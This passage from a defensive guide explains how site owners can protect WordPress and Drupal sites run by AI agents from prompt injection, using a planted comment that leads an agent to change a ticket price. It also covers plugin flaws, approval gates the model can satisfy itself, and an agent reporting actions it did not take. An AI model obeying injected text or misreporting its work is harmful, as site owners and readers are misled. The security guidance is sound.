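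4. **Restore what was wrong.** She compares the revisions of the post about the fair and puts back the old price. She takes deleted posts out of the trash and reverses bad decisions about comments. Restoring the whole site from a backup would be faster if the agent had changed hundreds of items, but it would also discard the comments and posts that people had added since.
5. **Remove the planted text.** This comes after restoring because a backup may bring the text back. She deletes the comment and then empties it from the trash, where an agent that lists comments by status could still find it. She searches posts, drafts and user biographies for copies, clears the cache, and has any chatbot read the site afresh.
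6. **Reconnect the agent.** She issues a new password, gives the account fewer permissions than before, and watches the first session.

If the client's record contains no planted text, the fifth step will find nothing. The agent may have ignored the rule about prices, as it did after the honest reader's remark. In that case nothing on the site needs cleaning, but it could happen again unless she changes what the account can do.

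These steps are not enough if the agent installed an unknown plugin, created an Administrator account, or saved a script that then ran in an administrator's browser. The owner should then assume an intruder has had full control. She needs to change every password, including the database's, replace the site's code with clean copies, and restore a backup from before the first suspicious change.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

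A backup is useful only if whatever damages the site can't damage the backup too. PocketOS and Grigorev both lost backups that lacked this separation, along with their live databases.

An agent with only an Editor account can't reach the host's backups, but a coding agent with the hosting account's credentials often can, because many hosts put the button for deleting backups in the same control panel as everything else. A backup plugin that sends copies to outside storage needs a password for that storage and commonly keeps it on the site, where an agent that can read the site's files and database may be able to find it.

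It is safer to have a separate service log in to the site and collect the backups, so that the site holds no password for the backup storage. Another option is storage that lets the site add new backups but not delete or overwrite old ones. In either case, the login for managing the backups should not be on any computer the agent can search.

The owner also needs copies from several dates. If a change goes unnoticed for five weeks, a backup service that keeps copies for only a month will have none from before the change. Restoring a site from a nightly backup can also lose up to a day of comments, form entries and orders. That is a nuisance for a small magazine, but a busy shop would probably want copies every few minutes.

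She should also restore a backup to a test site now and then, using a login the agent doesn't have. That way she would discover an empty or outdated backup while the live site still works, and she would learn how long a real recovery takes.

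## Limiting what the agent's account can do

When the magazine's owner reconnects her agent after the trouble with the ticket price, she gives its account fewer permissions than before. She should have limited them from the start. Security engineers use the term least privilege for the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. However, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it.

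The site's own software can enforce least privilege by refusing actions the agent's account isn't allowed to take, even when planted text has misled the model. An instruction to prefer the less powerful of two tools works only while the model obeys it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines that approach and also proposes training models to treat higher permissions as a last resort. Both methods might make accidents rarer, but neither can stop a model that has already gone wrong.

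### Six checks on one call

If the planted comment misleads the model and the client sends a call to change the ticket price to £15, a well-equipped site can still check that call in six ways before it saves anything.

1. Authentication establishes which account is calling. The agent's login is valid, so the call passes. This check keeps out strangers and does nothing about a misled agent.
2. Token scope gives one login fewer permissions than the account behind it. WordPress's application passwords have no such limit by default. According to *Application Passwords*, a page of WordPress's developer documentation, each belongs to one user account and the owner can revoke it separately. Until she does, the agent can use all of that account's permissions.
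3. Tool exposure determines which operations the site offers to agents at all. If the owner has switched off the tool for editing posts, the call fails here. The site must also refuse a hidden tool when a client calls it by name, since leaving it off a list doesn't disable it.
4. The permission check compares the operation with the account's role. An Editor may edit posts, so the call passes.
5. A check on the particular post asks whether this account may edit this one. It would stop an Author from changing a colleague's post, but an Editor may change anybody's.
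6. A rate limit refuses calls that come too fast. A single price change is well within any reasonable limit.

The call passes all six checks on the magazine's site because nobody has configured any of them to refuse it. The checks would work equally well whether or not the model had been misled, but they can only enforce limits that someone has set.

Rate limits help mainly against mass damage, but at ten calls a minute an agent could still rewrite 300 posts in half an hour. The limit gives the owner time to intervene only if something alerts her. *Agent Abilities for MCP*, a plugin that adds such controls to WordPress, logs each call it refuses for exceeding the limit, so a burst of refusals could alert her. A daily limit would suit the magazine better than a per-minute limit, because an agent that normally handles nine comments has no reason to make hundreds of calls.

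### The confused deputy

An agent that changes a price because a commenter told it to is a confused deputy, a program with high permissions that follows instructions from someone with low ones. WordPress would block the commenter from making the edit directly, but when the agent makes it, WordPress checks only the agent's permissions.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) attributes the problem to agents that use all their tools under a single identity, so an attacker who gains control through one piece of text can use every tool.

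On 24 June 2026, Drupal disclosed that its AI module gave agents some of the CMS's built-in actions as tools without the correct access checks (SA-CONTRIB-2026-055). On a site that let ordinary users talk to such an agent, a user could ask it for something their own account did not allow, without disguising the request. The flaw affected versions before 1.2.17, versions 1.3.0 to 1.3.7 and versions 1.4.0 to 1.4.2, and the next release in each series fixed it. Drupal rated it "moderately critical", at 10 out of 25.

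A second advisory from the same day, Drupal's *AI Agents* (2026), covers a tool that loaded content without sufficiently checking permissions (SA-CONTRIB-2026-056). This flaw could reveal content but not change it, and Drupal rated it "less critical", at 9 out of 25. It affected versions of the AI Agents module before 1.1.4, versions 1.2.0 to 1.2.4, and version 1.3.0. Versions 1.1.4, 1.2.5 and 1.3.1 fixed it. Drupal considered exploitation of both flaws theoretical.

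Developers can fix both by checking the permissions of the user who is talking to the agent. That check doesn't help the magazine, because the person talking to its agent is the owner, who is allowed to do anything, and the commenter's instructions arrive inside a tool's result. The owner can only reduce what the agent can do.

### The magazine's agent in four roles

The table uses the permissions that WordPress's documentation page *Roles and Capabilities* lists for each role on a single self-hosted site. The limits in the last column are cumulative, so each role also has the limits in the rows above it.

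| Role | What one successful injection could do | Work the agent could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Install a plugin, create another Administrator, change any setting, and do everything an Editor can | None |
| Editor | Change, publish or delete any post or page, approve or delete any comment, delete categories, save script in a post | Manage menus, settings, users and plugins |
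| Author | Publish a new post, upload files, change or delete posts by the agent's own account | Moderate all comments, correct other people's posts, edit pages |
| Contributor | Write a misleading draft, change or delete the agent's own drafts | Publish, upload pictures, correct its own posts after publication |

The magazine's agent does not need an Administrator account, but a role below Editor would not let it moderate every comment or correct colleagues' posts, as it does now.

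The Author role is more dangerous than it may look. An Author agent could not change the price in a colleague's post about the fair, but it could publish a new post announcing that the organisers had cancelled the fair. If the agent were a Contributor, that announcement would stay a draft until a person published it.

An Editor also has more power than the role's name suggests, because an Editor can save script in a post, and that script can act with the login of an Administrator who opens the post. The documentation describes a function, remove_cap(), that removes a single permission from a role. The owner could copy the Editor role for her agent and remove "unfiltered_html", the permission to save script, from the copy. Few corrections to prices or spelling involve script, so the agent would rarely need that permission.

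Suppliers often make it inconvenient to give an agent low permissions. In *WordPress Content Operations MCP server*, Workato tells customers with self-hosted sites to connect an account with at least an Editor or Administrator role. The WordPress Developer Blog recommends a dedicated user with limited permissions, but its sample configurations, which readers in a hurry will probably copy, log in as an administrator.

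Some tools don't work with a lower role. MainWP, which makes a dashboard for managing many WordPress sites, requires administrator-level permissions for all its agent tools. An account without them gets an error on every call, so MainWP tells users to limit which tools the agent can use or turn on a "safe mode" that blocks deletions.

OAuth can also give an agent more access than the owner intended. In the set-up described in WordPress VIP's *Connect an MCP client to Secure MCP*, the agent's token inherits the permissions of whoever approved the connection, so an owner who approves it while logged in as an Administrator gives the agent Administrator permissions. She should create the limited account first and approve the connection while logged in to that account.

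### Two accounts instead of one

The magazine's agent has two jobs, and the owner could give each to a separate agent with its own account. One would moderate comments. The other would have a Contributor account and write each correction as a draft for the owner to copy into the published post.

The planted comment would then reach only the moderating agent, which cannot change prices. The comment could still get that agent to approve an advertisement or delete a fair criticism, but the owner could reverse either action. The drafting agent reads no comments, although a freelancer's draft could still mislead it. The owner would have to apply corrections by hand, which would take perhaps a few minutes a day at a small magazine.

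WordPress has no built-in role for a comment moderator, so she would have to create one. The obvious permission to include is "moderate_comments", and *Roles and Capabilities* says a user also needs "edit_posts" to open the comments screen. But the same page ties editing and deleting every comment to "edit_others_posts", one of the permissions that let an Editor rewrite colleagues' articles. Whether the narrower role is enough depends on which permission the tool checks. If the tool requires "edit_others_posts", the role can't separate moderating comments from editing articles, and she has to switch off the post-editing tools for that connection instead.

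Splitting the work between agents helps only if they are kept separate. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread over several agents can combine into a capability that none of them has alone. If the moderating agent writes a daily summary of readers' complaints and the drafting agent works from it, a false price planted in a complaint can pass from one to the other. If a single client session holds both logins, the two are effectively one agent with both sets of permissions.

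### Rules finer than a role

A WordPress role sets which kinds of operation an account can perform. No standard role limits someone to editing the "What's On" section, or lets them correct spelling but not change figures. A human editor follows such limits because the owner has explained them, but for an agent, other software has to enforce them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels:

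- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen
- which object, recipient or amount the call may name
- how much of a tool's output goes back to the model
- how much authority the agent may pass to another agent

Website products mostly work on the first level. An owner could use WordPress.com's switches to let the agent update comments while leaving deletion off. The Next Web (2026) describes these switches as separate for each site.

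Other products restrict the login itself. Mandate App Security, a WordPress plugin, limits requests made with a single application password to a list of allowed permissions. It can also set an expiry date. PublishPress added a comparable setting to its permissions plugin. The company has a commercial interest in warning that an AI tool with an administrator's application password has "complete control over your site," but the warning is accurate.

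A few controls apply to the contents of a tool call. According to bethurban, an agent on WordPress VIP can write only the site settings on a fixed list, and the tool skips any others and gives a reason. *Agent Abilities for MCP* lets an administrator list the custom fields an agent may change, and can keep whatever the agent writes as a draft. A later version, described on the plugin's Swedish directory page, adds a switch that disables every writing tool at once. These designs are sensible but have little track record. Amir's directory entry for *Agent Abilities for MCP* showed about ten active installations in August 2026.

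In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested rules on arguments more thoroughly than any of these vendors has. Their program, also called Progent, sits between the agent and its tools. It checks the tool name and arguments of every call against a list of rules, blocks any call that no rule allows, and returns an error so the agent can continue its task.

One example is an agent that summarises a user's emails and posts the summary to the user's own Slack account. The rules allow it to read recent emails and to send Slack messages only to that user. When an email contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent tries to do so, but the call fails because no rule allows it to send email.

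Writing such rules by hand for every request would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the work goes on. An attacker might mislead that model too, so a conventional program checks whether each proposed change would allow any call that the old rules did not. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark of office tasks, 6% of changes needed approval.

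Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every widening of the rules to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each widening of them on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

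The researchers also tried a simpler defence that removes whole tools before the agent starts. It let more attacks through than Progent did, and the agent completed fewer tasks, because a tool is sometimes both necessary for the job and useful to the attacker. Per-operation switches have the same weakness. The magazine's drafting agent needs a tool that writes text, and switching that tool on lets the agent write bad text as well as good.

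The 1.0% figure is too optimistic for a website. An attack that forwards an inbox is easy to catch because it involves a tool or a recipient that the task doesn't need. The false ticket price is harder to catch because the agent enters it with the same tool it would use for a genuine correction, on a post it is supposed to correct, and only the wording differs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle agents that click through graphical interfaces, so the account's role is still the main limit on a browser agent in WordPress's admin pages.

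The owner could enforce her actual rule more closely with a small plugin on the site. Each time the agent saved a post, the plugin would compare the amounts of money in the old and new versions and block the change if they differed. That would have stopped the £15 edit whether it came from the planted comment or from an honest reader's remark. The plugin would also block price changes that the owner herself requested, so she would have to make those from her own account. It would not catch an added sentence saying that entry was now free.

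Mistaken refusals like this are a drawback, and an owner who finds a rule too annoying will switch it off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure these refusals alongside the attacks prevented. The survey recommends also counting the time a check adds and the work it makes for the user.

### When the checks themselves fail

All these limits depend on software that checks access correctly. AI Engine's MCP tools can edit posts, create users and change settings, and its access checks have failed repeatedly. The three flaws below let unauthorized people call those tools directly, without needing prompt injection or a model.

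| Flaw | Affected versions | Severity out of 10 | Who could use the tools | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5071 | 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 | 8.8 | Any logged-in user | Version 2.8.4 |
| CVE-2025-11749 | Up to 3.1.3 | 9.8 | Anyone, without an account | Version 3.1.4 and a new token |
| CVE-2026-8719 | 3.4.9 | 8.8 | Any logged-in user with a valid OAuth token | Version 3.5.0 |

The first was a missing permission check. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) explains that the plugin checked whether the caller had logged in but not what the caller's role allowed. Even a Subscriber, who can normally edit only their own profile, could become an Administrator. Setting up an access token did not fix this. Version 2.8.4, released on 18 June 2025, limited the tools to administrators by default. Sites were critically exposed only if their owners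 had turned on two settings that are off by default, which means far fewer than the plugin's 100,000 sites were at risk.

Because of the second flaw, sites with the "No-Auth URL" option turned on published the token where anyone could read it, according to Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025). That option is also off by default. Updating to 3.1.4 stopped the exposure, but owners still had to replace the token because anyone who had already copied it could keep using it. The blocked attacks that Wordfence recorded targeted this flaw.

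In May 2026 the first mistake appeared again in another part of the plugin. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) reports that version 3.4.9 accepted any valid OAuth token without checking that its holder was an administrator. The plugin therefore used evidence of who a user was to decide what they were allowed to do. According to the security company ZeroPath, version 3.5.0 fixed this with one central check that the user is an administrator.

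Restricting the tools to administrators was the right emergency repair, but it makes it harder to give an agent only the permissions it needs. In the version 2.8.4 code that Wordfence published, a client that presents the plugin's fixed token acts as the site's administrator. An owner who connected her agent with that token would give it every permission on the site, whatever role she intended. She could then limit it only by choosing which tools it could use.

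A plugin can also check a user's role correctly but fail to check whether that user has authority over a particular account. WPScan's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026) describes this flaw on multi-site networks. In versions up to 3.6.0, an Administrator of one site could take over any account on the network. Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.0* lists another flaw, CVE-2026-27407, which let an account with Editor permissions gain higher ones in versions up to 3.4.9.

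Researchers have kept finding vulnerabilities in the plugin. Wordfence's ten most recent entries for it date from 23 September to 30 October 2026 and include the error-log injection. Six of the ten concern missing permission checks. Five of these score 4.3 or lower, but the sixth, CVE-2026-110732, scores 7.5 and let attackers take over an administrator's account in versions up to 3.8.6.

This record doesn't prove that AI Engine is worse than its competitors. Wordfence pays researchers to find such flaws, including $2,145 for finding the exposed token, and a plugin with 100,000 installations attracts more researchers than a little-used one. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15015* describes a similar failure in a different product, MountDev AI MCP Connector, where versions up to 1.6.1 let outsiders obtain a token with an administrator's permissions.

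Installing one of these plugins therefore gives human attackers, as well as the owner's agent, a new way into the site. Limits on the agent's account cannot protect the site from someone who gets past the login and permission checks that enforce those limits. The owner should also install updates promptly, replace tokens after any exposure, and turn off the MCP server when no agent is using it.

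## Human approval before a change goes live

If the magazine's owner sees a change before it goes live, she can catch a false ticket price, which WordPress's permissions can't do. Suppliers of agent tools rely heavily on this kind of approval. When WordPress.com added its write operations, The Next Web reported that they came with "human approval at every step", and Anthropic's directory entry for the connector includes the promise that "Every change is confirmed by you."

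How well an approval requirement protects a site depends on which software enforces it. The model can ask the owner for approval in the conversation and report her answer to the site. The client can pause before each call and ask her to approve it. The site can hold the change until a person publishes it from another account. A misled model can report an approval the owner never gave, but it can't click a button in the client or publish from an account it can't log in to.

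### An answer the model reports

On WordPress.com, one tool, wpcom-mcp-content-authoring, creates, updates and deletes content. The *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* sets out a "safety protocol" for all three operations. The agent must first describe exactly what it plans to do, ask the user for explicit confirmation, and include that confirmation in the call as the user_confirmed parameter. To delete a category or tag, it must also set confirm_permanent_delete to true.

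When this works, the agent tells the owner that it wants to change the price from £12 to £15, she types "yes", and the model then writes a call containing user_confirmed. But her "yes" is only text in the conversation, and the model writes the whole call, including that parameter, so it could write the same call without asking her. By itself, user_confirmed therefore relies on the model following an instruction, as the rule about prices does.

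The server can refuse a call that lacks the parameter. This helps somewhat, because a model that skips the confirmation step by mistake gets an error and another chance to ask. According to the reference, write operations are "never auto-executed", but it describes no way for the server to check whether a person answered. WordPress.com's *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents* (2026), a support guide from May, doesn't describe one either. It says only that write operations request confirmation. WordPress.com may have an undocumented check, but an owner shouldn't count on one.

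An attacker could get around the approval protocol by adding a sentence to the planted comment saying that management has already approved the correction. A model that breaks the price rule without an attack may also fail to ask for approval. If the agent runs on a schedule while the owner is asleep, nobody is there to respond to its request.

A model can also take an owner's real approval to cover more than the owner meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. The magazine's agent could similarly treat "yes, tidy up the old posts" as consent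 to delete some of them.

### Confirmation tokens

MemberPress, a WordPress plugin for selling memberships and courses, asks for more than a yes-or-no value. MemberPress quotes its development team as saying that "just passing a boolean isn't strong enough consent for an action you can't undo." Six of its tools, including those for deleting a member and refunding a payment, therefore need two calls:

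1. The agent calls the tool with its arguments. The server changes nothing and returns a preview of the effect with a confirmation token, a string of characters that works as a one-time password.
2. The agent repeats the call with the same arguments and the token. The server checks the token and carries out the operation.

The token expires after 60 seconds and works only once, for that tool, those arguments and that user. So an agent can't preview a £10 refund and then use the token to refund £100.

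However, the server returns the token to the client that made the first call, in the same result the model reads, with a line explaining how to use it. The agent can therefore obtain the token without a person's help. MemberPress acknowledges that some clients complete both calls without showing the user anything, but attributes this to the client and calls it "not a gap in the safety layer." The server enforces two calls but doesn't ensure that a person approves the change.

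The tokens still reduce accidents. An agent that calls the wrong tool receives a preview before the change is made, and the plugin's activity log records the preview separately from the execution. But the time limit makes careful review difficult. If the owner's client shows her the preview at all, she has less than a minute to read it.

A token would prove that a person agreed only if the site delivered it somewhere the agent couldn't read, such as an admin page that requires the owner's login or a message to her phone. Even that would fail if the agent worked in her logged-in browser.

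Another plugin, Axtolab AI Connector, also requires a single-use token before an agent can publish, trash or restore a post, but Axtolab does not specify that a person must supply the token. In June 2026, version 1.0.3 added a setting for each connection that can allow sensitive actions, ask first, or block them. Blocking is the most dependable option because it does not require anyone to respond.

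The list of sensitive actions matters as much as the setting. In Axtolab (2026), the list includes publishing, deleting and restoring, AI image generation, and changes to prices and coupons in WooCommerce, the main shop plugin for WordPress. It does not include editing the text of a published post. An owner who chose "ask first" for price changes would be asked to approve a new price for a product in her shop, but apparently not a change to the £12 in the magazine's post, which WordPress stores as ordinary text.

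### A prompt in the client

After the model writes a call, the client can pause before sending it to the site and show the owner a prompt with a button that the model cannot press. If the planted comment had misled the agent, the £15 edit would not have gone live unless she approved it.

She might still approve it. In WordPress.com's format, a call that edits a post's text contains the complete new text. A client that only displays the call would show her one changed figure among several hundred words of markup, without the old version to compare it with.

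Many clients also let users allow a tool permanently, and then send its calls without asking. On WordPress.com, this can permit far more than the site owner expects, because one tool handles every kind of content change. If the client stores permissions by tool name, an owner who permanently allows the tool while the agent is fixing a typo also allows it to delete a category. After that, the only remaining sign of approval is user_confirmed, which the model sets itself. Permanent permission is just as broad in the WordPress MCP Adapter's default setup, where one tool executes every ability.

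WordPress.com's switches for individual operations still apply, whatever the client does. According to the May guide, enabling MCP for a single site turns on the reading tools automatically, but the owner must choose the writing tools before they are turned on.

The client's developer can also change when prompts appear. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in a notice added to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the prompt for each action, allowing actions it classifies as safe and blocking those it classifies as risky. An owner who connected her site in the spring because Claude asked before every change may find that it no longer does, and WordPress.com has no obvious way to detect which setting she uses.

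In tests Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But those attacks tried to steal data, commit fraud or collect passwords, which is more conspicuous than changing a ticket price. The check mainly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems, and a small edit to a post the agent is supposed to correct is none of these. It also compares each action with what the user asked for, so a rule about prices in the owner's message might be enough to block the edit. Anthropic's data comes from coding work, so it doesn't show whether such a rule would work.

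### Drafts and staging copies

The strongest arrangement is for the site to keep the agent's work out of public view until somebody else publishes it. WordPress.com's tools make a new post a draft by default, but the server applies that default only when the call gives no status. The agent can instead set the status to "publish", or to "future", which schedules the post to appear later without any further action.

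Saving an agent's changes as drafts ensures human approval only if the agent's account can't publish, as with a Contributor account. The person who approves the drafts needs a separate account that the agent can't access. If a browser agent works in a window where the owner is logged in as an Administrator, it can click the Publish button itself.

Corrections to published posts are harder to hold back, because WordPress has no built-in way for an agent to save them as a draft for later approval. The owner can copy corrections from separate drafts, as in the two-account arrangement, and some plugins add a queue of proposed edits. Drupal handles this better, because its Content Moderation module can keep the published version of a page live while a newer draft waits for an editor.

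A staging copy of the site suits larger jobs, such as a new menu or a changed header, but would be a clumsy way to fix a ticket price. The agent gets an account on the copy and none on the live site, and the owner checks the copy before she transfers the changes. If the transfer replaces the whole database, it will erase any comments readers left on the live site while she was checking.

### Approval gates with missing checks

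An approval step works only if the code that enforces it is correct. FlowDrop is a Drupal module for building and running AI workflows through a chat interface. A workflow can include a gate where it stops until a person approves. On 1 July 2026, Drupal's security advisory *FlowDrop* (2026) disclosed that the module did not sufficiently re-evaluate this gate when a workflow repeated its steps (SA-CONTRIB-2026-068). If a workflow edited posts one after another, approving the first edit could presumably have let the second through without anyone seeing it.

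An attacker needed permission to administer, create or edit workflows. Drupal considered exploitation theoretical and rated the flaw "moderately critical", at 12 out of 25. OSV's *CVE-2026-58590* (2026) rates it medium severity, at 5.4 out of 10, and classes it as missing authorisation. Version 1.6.0 fixed it.

A second Drupal advisory from the same day, also titled *FlowDrop* (2026), concerns missing permission checks (SA-CONTRIB-2026-067). Someone allowed to view other people's sessions could start workflows or send messages into another user's session. The advisory doesn't connect this to approvals, but a system that accepts approval through a chat message must check who sent it.

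Drupal Canvas, a page-building module, had two flaws in how it handled image uploads. One advisory reports that Canvas's AI chat did not check uploaded files well enough (Drupal, 2026), and another reports that Canvas checked a file's extension but not its actual type (Drupal, 2026). Neither flaw was in an approval gate, but both could lead to cross-site scripting, and such a script could in principle press an approval button with an editor's login. The Drop Times' *Drupal Advisories Flag Validation and Permission Risks in Contributed Modules* concludes that software has to recheck an approval just before acting on it.

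FlowDrop's developers later redesigned their approvals. The Drop Times' *FlowDrop 2.2 Moves Execution Confirmation Into Site Governance* (2026) describes two versions released on 9 August. In version 2.1, the need for approval could depend on whether a step's plugin declared side effects. Version 2.2 lets site administrators decide, so they can require approval even for a step its developer considers harmless.

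The administrators can let arguments written by a model add an approval requirement, but those arguments can never remove one. In WordPress.com's documented protocol, by contrast, an argument written by the model satisfies the requirement.

Version 2.2 also fixed a fault that let one approval authorise two simultaneous executions. The software now uses up each approval as it acts on it, and unanswered requests expire after 72 hours. But the update keeps existing waivers, and workflows that ran unattended before still do, so administrators have to find these and decide whether to keep them.

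### How carefully people review

Even an approval gate that works perfectly depends on the person who answers it. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop reading them. However, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of this, because most of the commands were probably safe to approve.

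In an experiment published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

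The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic released the results to justify replacing approval prompts with its own product. The magazine's owner would probably be better at catching a wrong ticket price than the testers were at catching bad shell commands, because she knows what the fair costs. Even so, a catch rate near 13.6% gives little protection.

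In the earlier example, 360 comments, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, gave an attacker about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls to about 27% if the owner catches 13.6% of the bad changes, and to about 3.5% if she catches 90%. Approval can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only if she reads the changes before approving them.

People also disable approval prompts that annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is the best argument against requiring approval for every change, since a site owner who tires of approving punctuation edits may turn off the prompts for price changes as well.

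The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. That suggests people pay more attention to a complete piece of work than to its separate steps. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the proposed design, so the higher rate doesn't prove they are good at spotting danger.

Adobe's merchandising team reviews this kind of work after it is finished. Its agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode. Engineers then receive each completed change as a pull request, a proposal that shows every altered line and stays pending until someone accepts it. The example comes from Anthropic's own customer stories, which don't include how many errors the engineers catch. But the magazine needs something similar, with one list of proposed changes a day and no interruptions in between.

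### What the reviewer needs to see

The agent usually writes the description that the owner reads before she approves a change. WordPress.com's protocol relies on these descriptions throughout. Before deleting a comment, the agent must show her the commenter's name, the post's number and a preview of the text, all of which reach her through the model. If the model is mistaken, or follows injected instructions about what to write, the agent does something other than what she approved. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a model can misreport its actions even when nobody is attacking it.

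Anthropic's automated reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that a persuasive agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The test set was small, and a human reviewer may react differently, but the site owner would be wise to look at the change before reading the agent's reasons for it.

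The person approving a change needs to see the actual difference between the old and new versions. The site's software should compute this from the stored text and the text in the agent's call, because a comparison written by the agent is only a summary. An ordinary page preview isn't enough, because many changes don't show in it.

| Change | What a preview shows | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
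| A price goes from £12 to £15 | The new price, which looks normal | Both prices side by side |
| The "Book tickets" link leads to a different site | The same words | The old and new addresses |
| The post gains text in invisible letters or a code comment | Nothing | The stored markup |
| The post asks search engines to leave it out | Nothing | The value of that field |
| The post's web address changes | The same page | Both addresses |
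| Publishing also emails subscribers | Nothing | The newsletter setting |

The changed link is probably the most dangerous of these for readers. One changed letter in the address could send them to a copy of the booking page that collects card numbers, and the post would look the same. An owner who approves invisible text may help spread an injection.

WordPress's built-in revision comparison can't serve as approval for an edit to a published post, because it shows the edit only after it has been saved and is therefore public. It is still a good way to check the edit afterwards.

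### Which of the magazine's changes to review

On an ordinary morning the magazine's agent might decide on nine comments and make three corrections. If the owner had to approve all twelve, the agent would save her little time, and she would soon approve them without looking. It makes more sense for her to review only the changes that she can't undo or that could do real damage before anybody noticed.

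| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Approve a comment without links | Goes through, and she skims the list later |
| Approve a comment with a link | Waits for her |
| Correct a spelling in a published post | Goes through if no figure, link or markup has changed |
| Change a price, date, link or contact detail | Waits for her |
| Write a new post | Stays a draft until she publishes it |
| Trash a post | Waits for her |
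| Delete a category, tag or picture | Switched off |

Pictures are in the last row because WordPress.com's documentation is inconsistent about whether deleting them is permanent. According to its tools reference, deleted media go to the trash, but the May guide lists the deletion as permanent.

With these rules, perhaps two or three of the twelve changes would wait for her each morning. Spending a minute on each is worthwhile to keep false prices and dangerous links off the site. A shop that updates hundreds of prices a day would need another method, such as software that compares each price with the supplier's list and holds only those that don't match.

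The site's software has to decide which edits need approval. If the model decides whether an edit counts as a spelling correction, an injected instruction can lead it to label a price change as one. The small plugin that blocks changes to amounts of money could instead hold them for the owner's approval. She could then approve a price change she had asked for with one click, so she would have less reason to turn the plugin off.

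Some harmful edits would still get through. Changing one letter turns "the fair is now open to all" into "the fair is not open to all", and a program that looks for figures, links and markup would let it pass as a spelling correction. If the plugin also sent her a list of the day's unreviewed edits, with the old and new words side by side, she could find the change that evening.

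## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Approval protects the magazine only if the owner notices a bad change. Filters and model training only make it less likely that the model proposes one. Another approach is to build the agent so that a comment cannot cause an edit, even if the model treats the comment as true. The planted comment about the fair could raise the ticket price because the model that read it also chose which tool to use next.

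The principle behind such designs, as stated in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The researchers think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe while it depends on today's kind of language model. Their designs therefore give up some flexibility, with the amount depending on the job.

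### Planning before reading

In the simplest of these designs, the model writes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. It turns the owner's request into a fixed list of tool calls. Ordinary software then makes those calls and rejects any others.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan has two steps, reading today's calendar and emailing the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email, because the body comes from the calendar.

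On the magazine's site, a moderation plan would fetch the waiting comments and set the status of each. It would contain no call to update a post, so the planted comment could not change the ticket price.

A fixed plan gives less protection when the tools it allows are powerful. An assistant whose plan allows only finding and moving files could still move the wrong ones to a public drive. So if the magazine's agent plans to correct a post, the plan should specify the post as well as the tool.

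Some jobs also can't be planned in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by whether one sequence of calls would work regardless of the data. The agent had to look at the data before choosing its next step in only 5% of the office tasks, but in 43.8% of the banking tasks. "Fix whatever mistakes readers have reported" also requires this, since the agent has to read the comments to find out which posts to open.

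### One model reads and another acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models so that it could read its user's email without obeying the senders. The model he called privileged receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

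An ordinary program connects the quarantined and privileged models. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, the program stores the address under a name such as $VAR and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can output a command to send an email to $VAR, and the program fills in the real address when it runs the command.

The quarantined model can still follow injected instructions. It might put the attacker's address in $VAR, and the privileged model would then send the email there without seeing the address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, separating the models protects the choice of tool, but an attacker may still manipulate the data passed to a correctly chosen tool.

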